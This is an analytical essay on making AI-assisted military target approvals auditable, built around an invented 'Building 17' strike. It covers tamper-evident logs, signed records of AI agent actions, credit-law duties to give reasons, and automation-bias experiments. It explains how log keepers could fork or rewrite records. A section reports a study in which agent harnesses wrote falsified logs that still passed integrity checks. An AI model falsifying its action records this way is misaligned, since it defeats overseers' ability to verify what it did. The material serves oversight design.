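It is unclear whether any targeting process uses these matrices. Military intelligence staff know the method. A British Ministry of Defence handbook for analysts includes it, and it is one of nine techniques in a 2009 US government guide, but both publications cover intelligence analysis in general. The nine elements that US agencies examine when they vet a target don't include a comparison with rival explanations, so an agency could concur on Building 17 without anyone having written down "the militia has left" as a possibility.

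## Logs that reveal tampering

A grade, a matrix or a lineage graph helps an investigator only if nobody has changed it since the decision. Suppose the commander approves a strike on Building 17, it kills a family living there, and an inquiry begins. Several people now have a reason to change the nomination's record, and some have the means. Someone in the targeting cell could change the date of the nine-year-old observation in E1 to last year. An analyst could write a warning about E2 and E3 and backdate it to before the strike. An administrator, perhaps on the commander's orders, could delete a reviewer's real warning.

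Passwords and access lists offer little protection here, because these people are supposed to have access.

### Append-only, tamper-evident and tamper-proof

An append-only log accepts new entries but has no function for changing or removing old ones. An administrator who can write directly to the disk may still be able to change or remove them. A tamper-evident log lets a later reader detect that someone changed or deleted an entry. A tamper-proof log would make such changes impossible.

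Cryptography can reveal tampering with a log but can't prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that preventing deletion takes hardware, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, and someone can still destroy those. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) advises buyers who hear the phrase "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the system doesn't write itself.

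### A hash chain for Building 17

Hashes, the short codes that software can use to match identical values, can also reveal that a file has changed. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into a 32-byte code. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it. Here are three entries for Building 17, with short invented codes:

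| Entry | Content | What the software hashes | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, the cell submits the nomination with E1 to E5 | Entry 1 | a41f |
| 2 | 10:30, an analyst warns that E2 and E3 may share a source | a41f and entry 2 | 93c0 |
| 3 | 11:15, the commander approves the strike | 93c0 and entry 3 | 5be7 |

If an administrator deletes entry 2, the software has to hash entry 3 with a41f, and the result is no longer 5be7. Anyone who wrote down 5be7 at the time can tell that something at or before the approval has changed. But if the administrator controls every copy of that code, the administrator can recalculate the chain, and the shortened version will pass every check.

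Entry 1 should also contain the hash of a saved copy of each evidence item. The US target folder draws on live data, so without those hashes, the log could prove that the commander approved the nomination but not what the folder contained at that time.

Long hash chains are slow to check because, to prove that an entry is present, the log's keeper must supply a hash for every later entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that the average proof for a log of 80 million entries would contain 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB.

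### Merkle trees and their proofs

A Merkle tree cuts this down by hashing entries in pairs. Let a, b and c be the hashes of the three Building 17 entries, and let H be the hash function. The software combines a and b, then combines the result with c:

g = H(a, b)

root of three entries = H(g, c)

The root depends on every entry, so changing any of them changes it.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log. Suppose the analyst who wrote the warning in entry 2 has kept the root and later wants to check that the warning is still in the log. The keeper sends a and c. The analyst hashes their own copy of the warning to get b, combines it with a to get g, and combines g with c. If the result matches the root, the log contains the warning word for word.

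A consistency proof shows that a newer log only adds to an older one. The day after the strike, staff enter a correction stating that Building 17 was a home. If d is the hash of that entry, the tree becomes:

h = H(c, d)

root of four entries = H(g, h)

An investigator who has both roots asks for the hashes g, c and d. The first two should reproduce the old root, and all three should reproduce the new one. If they do, the investigator can tell that the first three entries are unchanged without reading them. Staff can therefore correct a mistake without erasing the original entry.

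These proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. In a log of one million entries, either proof would fit on a printed page. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so an inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives a limit of one more hash for a consistency proof, or 672 bytes.

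### Keys that the machine destroys

Schneier and Kelsey designed their log for a machine that an attacker might take over and that only sometimes connects to a trusted computer. A headquarters in the field, with an unreliable link, is in a similar position. The method works like this:

1. The machine and the trusted computer share a secret key, A₀.
2. For each entry, the machine extends a hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the chain's latest value. Nobody can produce a valid code without the key.
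3. The machine hashes the key to get the next one, so that A₁ = H(A₀), and permanently deletes the old key.

Nobody can run a hash function backward, so someone who takes over the machine after 100 entries gets the key for the next entry but none of the earlier keys. Cryptographers call this forward security. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can recompute every key and detect the damage when it next receives the log.

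This kind of log is a good defense against a cover-up planned only after the strike, because the keys for the earlier entries no longer exist. It fails against an administrator who planned ahead and copied A₀. It also can't protect entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because the attacker then controls what it records. If the connection were always fast and reliable, the machine could send each entry to the trusted computer immediately.

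Schneier and Kelsey also suggest linking logs by having two machines exchange their latest chain values and record each other's in their own logs. If the cell that nominated Building 17 exchanged values with an air operations center every hour, anyone rewriting the cell's log would have to rewrite the center's too.

### Logs with a dishonest keeper

Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's keeper may be dishonest from the start. Each time someone submits an entry, the keeper has to sign and return a new root. The submitter passes the root on to auditors, who demand inclusion and consistency proofs. The log uses a history tree, which is nearly the same as the Merkle tree above.

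They tested it on four million system messages from 13 university servers, replayed 20 times to make 80 million. On one core of a desktop processor of the time, the program added 1,750 entries a second, or an estimated 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures. An inclusion proof for a randomly chosen entry averaged 3,100 bytes, more than the 640 bytes above, partly because each node of the tree also stored details for searching.

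The main drawbacks were heavy storage use and slow access to old entries. The messages took up 14.0 GB and the tree another 13.6 GB. The program produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries held in memory, but only 32 a second when it had to find entries anywhere on the disk. Neither should matter much to a targeting cell, which makes far fewer entries than a busy mail server.

With the search feature, people can flag an entry as they submit it, and an auditor can later request every flagged entry, with a proof that none is missing. If people flagged objections in a targeting log, an investigator could get all the flagged objections to Building 17 without knowing beforehand who had made them. The search would not return objections that nobody had flagged.

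But auditors have to check the log. Crosby and Wallach warn that a log keeper who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper undetected with the entries it covers.

### Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

The best-known system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. To decide whether a site is genuine, a browser checks a certificate issued by one of many authorities. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, an impostor can pose as a bank. Authorities therefore enter certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees, and website owners watch these logs for certificates they didn't request. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

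The logs let victims of a bad certificate notice it, though they don't prevent it from being issued. Laurie and colleagues also intend for browsers to eventually reject any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue.

Mission-planning software could copy that rule by refusing a target unless the approval came with a signed receipt from the log. This is one of the few ways a tamper-evident log could stop a problem before a strike, although the receipt would prove only that the approval was on record. Military commands would want an exception for lost connections, and staff in a hurry might come to use it routinely.

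A dishonest keeper could also keep two versions of the log. After the strike on Building 17, the keeper could show the inquiry a log without the analyst's warning and show the analyst a log that includes it. Each version would have its own root, and every proof would pass. The inquiry and the analyst would discover the fork only if they compared roots.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave it to other mechanisms. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors constantly exchange the roots they receive, or that the keeper publish each root where everyone sees the same one. An outside party that keeps and compares roots is often called a witness. Anyone on the internet can serve as a witness for a public certificate log, but a command would have to appoint witnesses for a classified log.

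### Signed records of AI actions

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a general version of the idea. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that checks a signed statement, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The examples concern software suppliers, but the service doesn't need to interpret a statement's contents to log it.

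*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts this architecture to AI agents. The organization that runs the agent signs a record of each important action, and an independent "evidence custodian" with no stake in the agent's behavior keeps the log. A record includes hashes of the agent's input and output, the tools it used and a sequence number.

Each record can also hold three times: when the action finished, when software captured it, and when the custodian admitted it to the log. This would help expose backdating. If an analyst invented a warning after the strike on Building 17, the analyst could give it a time before the strike, but the custodian's admission time would be after the strike. The document is one person's draft, written with payments and contracts in mind, and it expired in October 2026.

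Several research systems apply the same methods to AI agents. *Mandato* (2026) chains records of what an agent had permission to do and periodically adds timestamped roots. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) is meant to add less than a millisecond per event, and lists completeness as a non-goal because some events may never reach the recorder. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a log of policy decisions that has no witness protocol, so its users would need another way to detect a fork.

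Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, and the first of these duties applies from December 2027. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. One international and one European standard on AI logging were near completion in September 2026.

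### False and missing entries

If someone enters E1 with a false date, a hash chain preserves the false date. Birkholz and colleagues likewise note that registering a statement with their service proves only that its issuer made it, and that issuers can choose which statements to submit.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents. The program that runs an agent, known as a harness, usually also writes the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false logs, leaving out a reply from the AI model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check all 28 times. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

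Logs can have gaps without any dishonesty. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's attempted actions and recorded neither the attempts nor the rejections, so each log looked complete.

Comparing a log with a second one exposed tampering far better than careful reading did. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs. The most reliable of three AI readers flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, while groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. The second log recorded the messages between the harness and the model from outside the harness, and software compared the two logs. On a separate set of runs, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

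Zhao proves that a second log is necessary. If two histories differ only in an unapproved action that nobody logged, their logs are identical, so no test of the log can tell them apart, however many signatures it has. One action from an independent record and a complete approval log with no matching approval are enough to prove a violation.

An aircraft's record of weapon releases could serve as the second log. If it showed four strikes and the approval log contained only three approvals, the inquiry would know to ask about the strike with no recorded approval. The image archive's access records might confirm that nobody in the cell had opened last month's photograph of families at Building 17.

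### Who could hold the root of a classified log

A root is 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal the entries, so in principle an outsider could hold one without clearance to read the log. Its timing could still be sensitive, because a root sent after every approval would reveal how busy the targeting cell was. Sending roots on a fixed hourly schedule would reveal much less.

The candidates differ mainly in how easily the people under investigation could influence them:

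| Holder | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another command | Already has a secure connection | May answer to the same senior officers |
| An inspector general | Has a duty to investigate | Usually works within the same department |
| A legislative committee | Is outside the chain of command | May lack staff to check proofs regularly |
| An ally | Has its own chain of command | May have supplied evidence or joined the strike |
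| An international body | Is the most independent | Needs the state's consent |

A command could send each root hash of the log to several auditors. Crosby and Wallach's design needs only one honest auditor to detect tampering, provided that auditor receives every root hash, so a commander who wanted to hide a change would need all the auditors to cooperate.

Arms control is a possible basis for the international option. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) note that states worry about a rival gaining an advantage by breaking an arms agreement, so many agreements include ways to verify compliance. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) argues that secure records could help prove that attacks by armed uncrewed vehicles were under human control. A treaty body could hold the roots and ask for particular entries only when someone alleged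 a violation.

A root protects only the log entries that precede it. If the cell sends one at 11:00 and the commander approves Building 17 at 11:15, the keeper can rewrite the approval until the next root goes out. The cell should therefore send an extra root with each approval, before the strike, even though this reveals some of its activity. A SHA-256 root is 64 characters in hexadecimal, so a unit with no data link could read it over the phone.

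### Keeping, destroying and opening the records

A root can't restore a deleted entry. If someone wipes the server, an outside party who holds the root can prove that the log existed but not what was in it. Preserving the contents requires full copies, and at least one should be under a different administrator.

Military commands also have legitimate reasons to destroy records, such as protecting a source or clearing out superseded target lists. Crosby and Wallach's "safe deletion" lets a log's keepers remove entries under an agreed rule and prove that each deleted entry was one they didn't have to keep. In one test, deleting everything except a single server's messages left about 2% of the entries and shrank the log to about 2% of its original size.

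Auditors must finish any checks that depend on log entries before those entries can be safely deleted. The deletion rule can use only details that the log has indexed from the start. For example, if a command wants to keep everything about Building 17 after an allegation about it, the log must already have indexed its entries by target.

The agreed period may be too short. Emirdag's draft has standard retention labels of one to seven years, but they are informational and don't prevent deletion. Directive 206 usually requires copies of short-lived sources to be kept for at least one year, and an allegation could surface after that.

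Not every investigator needs to read the whole log. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each entry has its own encryption key, which depends partly on the type of entry, so the trusted computer can give an investigator the keys to the approvals but not the source reports. The investigator can still check that the whole chain is intact, but can't change any of it.

Under Emirdag's draft, an organization can remove a sensitive value from a single field, and the record keeps the value's hash and a reference to the policy that justified the removal. The published record of E2 could omit the human source's name, and a judge with the right clearance could later check the name against the hash. A plain hash could expose the name, because someone with a list of suspected sources could hash every name and look for a match. Software can prevent this by combining the name with a secret random value before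 hashing it.

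## Credit scoring's mandatory reasons as a precedent

A tamper-evident log can prove that the commander approved the strike on Building 17 at 11:15, but the entry doesn't have to include a reason. By contrast, US lenders have had to give specific reasons since the 1970s when they refuse someone credit, and many now have to do so when software made the decision.

### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender that refuses an application has 30 days from receiving the complete application to state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty also covers closing an account and refusing to raise a credit limit.

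The reasons must be specific. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, adds these points:

- The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if their link to repayment isn't obvious. The age of the applicant's car is one example.
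- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- If a person made the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the record that this person reviewed.
- If software and a person both took part, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score was borderline and a person then refused the application, they must come from both.

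The last two rules would suit targeting well. Under them, a commander who had read only a one-page brief on Building 17 couldn't cite all five items in the folder as reasons for approving the strike.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a separate duty, closer to provenance: a lender that relied on a consumer report must name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. This duty also applies to landlords, employers and insurers. Meeting it doesn't satisfy the first law, because "we used your credit report" identifies a source without giving a reason.

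Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that the statutes and the regulation don't define "principal reasons" well, so lenders have had to choose how to calculate them.

### A scorecard with three baselines

In a traditional scorecard, each factor earns points, which add up to the score. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, explain that the points come from multiplying the weight of evidence for each category by a fitted coefficient. To find the reasons for a refusal, software compares the applicant's points on each factor with a baseline and ranks the shortfalls. It then looks up the reason code, a number attached to a standard phrase, for each of the largest shortfalls.

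Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 120:

| Factor | Applicant | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization (share of available credit in use) | 20 | 60 | 35 | 33 |
| Late payments | 45 | 75 | 70 | 52 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 50 | 40 | 37 |
| Total | 110 | 185 | 145 | 122 |

The applicant fails by 10 points. These are the points lost against each baseline:

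| Factor | Against the maximum | Against all applicants | Against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 40 | 15 | 13 |
| Late payments | 30 | 25 | 7 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | None | None |

Utilization is the leading reason when the applicant is compared with the maximum, but late payments are the leading reason when the comparison is with the average applicant. The official interpretation lists the two averages as acceptable baselines, along with any method that gives substantially similar results, and doesn't mention the maximum. For this applicant, the two averages also produce different leading reasons, so a lender could follow the rules and put either factor first.

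A notice with four reasons would include both factors, so the disagreement does little harm here. The order matters more for the key factors behind a credit score, which the lender must list by importance. On a scorecard with a dozen factors, the baseline can also determine which ones are left out.

### Reasons from complex models

Many lenders now use models that don't add up points. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for explaining these models' decisions. It groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognize, uses an approved profile as the reference, and divides the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors with Shapley values. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons given to the applicant.

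Shanklin and colleagues found that this method can leave out the factor an applicant most needs to check. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to credit history and utilization, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilization figure was a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

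Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the measured effect of each factor is zero.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the baseline matters. They simulated credit records from a known formula, so they knew each applicant's true risk, and trained a model on the results. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 who had narrowly passed. The model's leading reason matched the one from the true formula for 93% of the refused applicants.

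They then compared each refused applicant with the 50 most similar applicants who had narrowly passed, instead of 50 chosen at random from that group. The leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. In one case, chosen because the change was unusually large, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. Late payment was the leading reason in the first comparison. Everyone in the second group had also paid late, so credit card use became the leading reason.

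So the choice of comparison changed the leading reason far more often than the model's errors did.

### Whether the notices work

A notice can fail because the reasons are inaccurate, the applicant doesn't understand them, or errors go uncorrected. Researchers have mostly studied accuracy.

The nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on lending models built for the study. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) covers the tools' fidelity to the model and their consistency with one another. Its fact sheet, *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, concludes that the tools hold promise and that guidance from regulators could make their use more consistent. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a test of the tools and doesn't cover the letters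 that lenders send.

There is much less evidence that applicants understand the notices. The rules may not help, because they let a lender write "length of residence" without explaining whether the applicant moved too recently. Knight (2024), in a legal note, doubts that notices can educate consumers when models use a vast and changing set of factors, some with no intuitive link to creditworthiness. Knight favors light regulation so that lenders can keep using such models.

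Correcting an error depends on what the applicant can do after receiving the reason. Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide, explains that someone refused credit because of a consumer report can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute it. This lets the applicant drill down from the reason to the record behind it. None of the studies above measured how many applicants used this process or how many errors they removed.

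Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027, when banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has also extended its rules to those two activities.

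### The 2022 and 2023 circulars

As lenders adopted machine learning, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that the duty to give reasons applied even to models that nobody could fully explain. A lender's failure to understand its own model was no defense, and a lender that couldn't give accurate reasons wasn't allowed to use the model. The circular also warned that explanation methods added afterward only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to check the approximation.

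The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against giving vague reasons, and against ticking the closest box on the checklist in Regulation B's sample form when it wasn't the real reason. If a lender refused someone because of their profession, based on a model's output, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rules. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too broad.

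The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including the 2022 circular (National Consumer Law Center [NCLC], 2025) and the 2023 circular (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). NCLC describes the withdrawal as a pause for review, not a rejection of the content. The statute, Regulation B and the official interpretation stayed in force, and courts can still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive.

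A new CFPB rule took effect on July 21, 2026. As NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains, the rule takes the position that the Act doesn't cover lending practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the duty to give reasons. That duty may now matter more, since a false or shifting reason can be evidence of intent.

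The duty has survived, but federal enforcement looks weaker. The CFPB said in 2025 that it was reducing enforcement. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, November 2026) reported a complaint by the advocacy group Better Markets that another federal bank regulator's AI framework ignored the fair-lending risks of refusing applicants without clear reasons.

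### The EU ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law takes a different approach. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025.

The General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that a company could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. For Building 17, the equivalent would be to state that the case is much weaker without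 the human source and the nine-year-old entry.

The court also dealt with secrecy. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A military command has better grounds for secrecy than a credit agency, but the same arrangement could work, with a cleared outsider examining the full reasons even if the public never did.

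### What military rules require

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, one of which is that AI should be "traceable." Relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. This principle applies to the system as a whole, so a command could document its image classifier thoroughly without recording why it approved a particular building as a target.

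The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The controls must be understandable to trained operators and give clear feedback on the system's status. The directive also applies the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles to AI in these weapons. But it covers weapon systems, so software that only proposes targets to human reviewers probably falls outside it. It also doesn't require a statement of reasons for each target.

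The traceability rule in Directive 505, the intelligence agencies' policy on AI, comes closer. It would help someone reconstruct the label in E5, but it wouldn't show whether the label persuaded anyone.

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, a category that includes credit scoring. The Act excludes military, defense and national security uses, so a European can have a right under it to an explanation of a refused loan but not of an air strike.

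United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 its member states agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine. They have since discussed whether autonomous weapons should be traceable and explainable. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to a review conference in 2026. The talks focus on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so an agreement might not cover software that nominates targets for a commander to approve. A single state can also block stronger wording, because the group must reach consensus.

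### Where the comparison with credit fails

The biggest difference is who receives the reasons. A loan applicant knows whether the late payment on the report happened, and can spot a mistake that nobody at the bank would notice. A family living in Building 17 knows better than any analyst whether it is a militia store, but nobody will send them the nomination. Telling them could warn the militia if the nomination was correct.

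A wrongly refused borrower also survives the error. They may lose a home or pay more for a loan, which is serious, but they can dispute the report and apply again, so a notice that arrives 30 days later is still useful. Reasons given after a strike can help investigators and perhaps other families, but not the people it killed.

Lenders also get better feedback than military commands do. They learn whether the people they approved repaid their loans, although Sudjianto and Burakov point out that lenders usually learn nothing about the people they refused. A command may never find out what was in a building it destroyed, so it is much harder for it to check whether its usual reasons are good ones.

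Finally, credit law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, which is the decision that harms the applicant. US target vetting does nearly the reverse, since an agency must explain an objection but not an agreement. Agreeing is therefore easier for an agency with 20 targets to consider.

### The case for requiring reasons anyway

Congress expected the duty to give reasons to deter discrimination as well as help applicants catch mistakes. The 2022 circular quotes a court's view that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will "effectively be discouraged" from discriminating. That deterrence would begin before any applicant read a notice. A commander who expects an inspector to compare a written reason with the evidence record has a similar motive to be careful, even if no civilian ever sees the reason.

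The duty can also keep some software out of use. If a command adopted the position of the 2022 circular, it couldn't buy a system that produced a score of 98% without accurate reasons for it. Several other credit rules would carry over with little change:

| Credit rule | Equivalent for a target nomination |
|---|---|
| "Failed to reach the qualifying score" isn't a reason | "The software rated it 98%" isn't a reason |
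| Reasons must come from what the decision-maker reviewed | The approver may cite only items that they opened or that someone briefed to them |
| Don't tick the nearest box | "Militia store" isn't enough without the evidence for current use |
| Name the company that supplied the report | Name the original source, or record that it is unknown |

Nobody has shown that the duty to give reasons makes lenders more careful, and there are good grounds for doubt. A lender can give an innocuous reason to hide a discriminatory one, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. A busy targeting cell could paste the same sentence into every nomination or ask a language model to write a convincing one. Someone with the authority to send a nomination back therefore needs to read the reasons, and some of them need to be checked later against the evidence.

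Writing reasons would also take time, but a sentence or two per target may be enough. For Building 17, the approver might have to write that the case rests mainly on one person's claim and a nine-year-old entry. To write that, the approver would have to look up the date of information, which the current vetting form doesn't require.

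## Experiments on reviewers who are shown the evidence

An approver who has seen the weaknesses in the case for Building 17 may still approve the strike. Researchers have studied versions of this problem with cadets, online workers and the general public. In a typical experiment, a program recommends an answer, and some participants also see an explanation or the program's confidence. The researchers then count how often participants accept wrong recommendations.

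These experiments didn't use lineage graphs or source grades, and they didn't recruit targeting analysts, so they apply to evidence records only by analogy.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, such as a false "storage site" label on Building 17. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a reviewer might assume that a building is unprotected because no warning from the no-strike list appeared. Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

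The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject advice that deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from the ship's combat system.

Between the two lies appropriate reliance, which researchers define in different ways. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, separate two definitions:

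- Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong.
- Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice when the AI is more likely than they are to be right, and otherwise rejects it.

Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded definition. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even in the rare cases where it is wrong. The definition also suits targeting because a command may never learn what was in a building it destroyed. But to apply it, a reviewer needs some idea of how accurate the software is on similar buildings, and nobody in the Building 17 cell knows this about the classifier behind E5.

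### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told them either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that it was still being tested and trained.

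When people were told that the AI was well tested, the share who changed their answers rose by less than two percentage points. Their background in AI mattered more. The estimated chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

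The curve is a loose measure of automation bias because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The task was also hard for the public. Participants averaged 53% correct in practice rounds with no time limit, when guessing would give 50%, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

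| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when the AI gave it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for a reviewer because it covers only trials in which the AI was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On this measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to be misled. They were just as likely to reject good advice.

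The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when its testing was described as unfinished. The civilians made almost no distinction. This suggests that some people will use a classifier's error rate if they are shown it. In the experiment, however, the researchers randomized both the description and whether the advice was right, so the description could not help participants judge a particular piece of advice.

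Military training may explain the cadets' results, but the study can't establish that. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar, and they knew more about AI. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%.

Experiments on other military tasks give mixed evidence on disclosure. In an underwater mine detection experiment, participants who knew the software's false-alarm rate trusted it more and applied a more consistent standard. In an infantry experiment, 24 people used a device that showed where friendly soldiers were, sometimes with a 10-second delay. The delay increased false alarms, and participants leaned toward engaging whether or not the researchers had told them about it. A date beside E1 might have as little effect if the reviewer doesn't know how to allow for it.

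### Explanations that increased agreement

Explanations concern the case at hand, so they should help more than a general description of the adviser. Many early studies found that people decided better when the AI's advice came with an explanation. But the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people, so participants could improve just by agreeing with it more often.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) removed that shortcut by choosing questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written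 argument for the logic questions.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together, they reached 89% with only the AI's confidence figure and 88% with highlighted words as well. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, and explanations written or chosen by a person did no better than the AI's own.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations helped somewhat when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes for themselves. In targeting, the two effects don't cancel out. Well-presented evidence could speed up the approval of sound nominations and also make an unsound one, such as Building 17, harder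 to reject.

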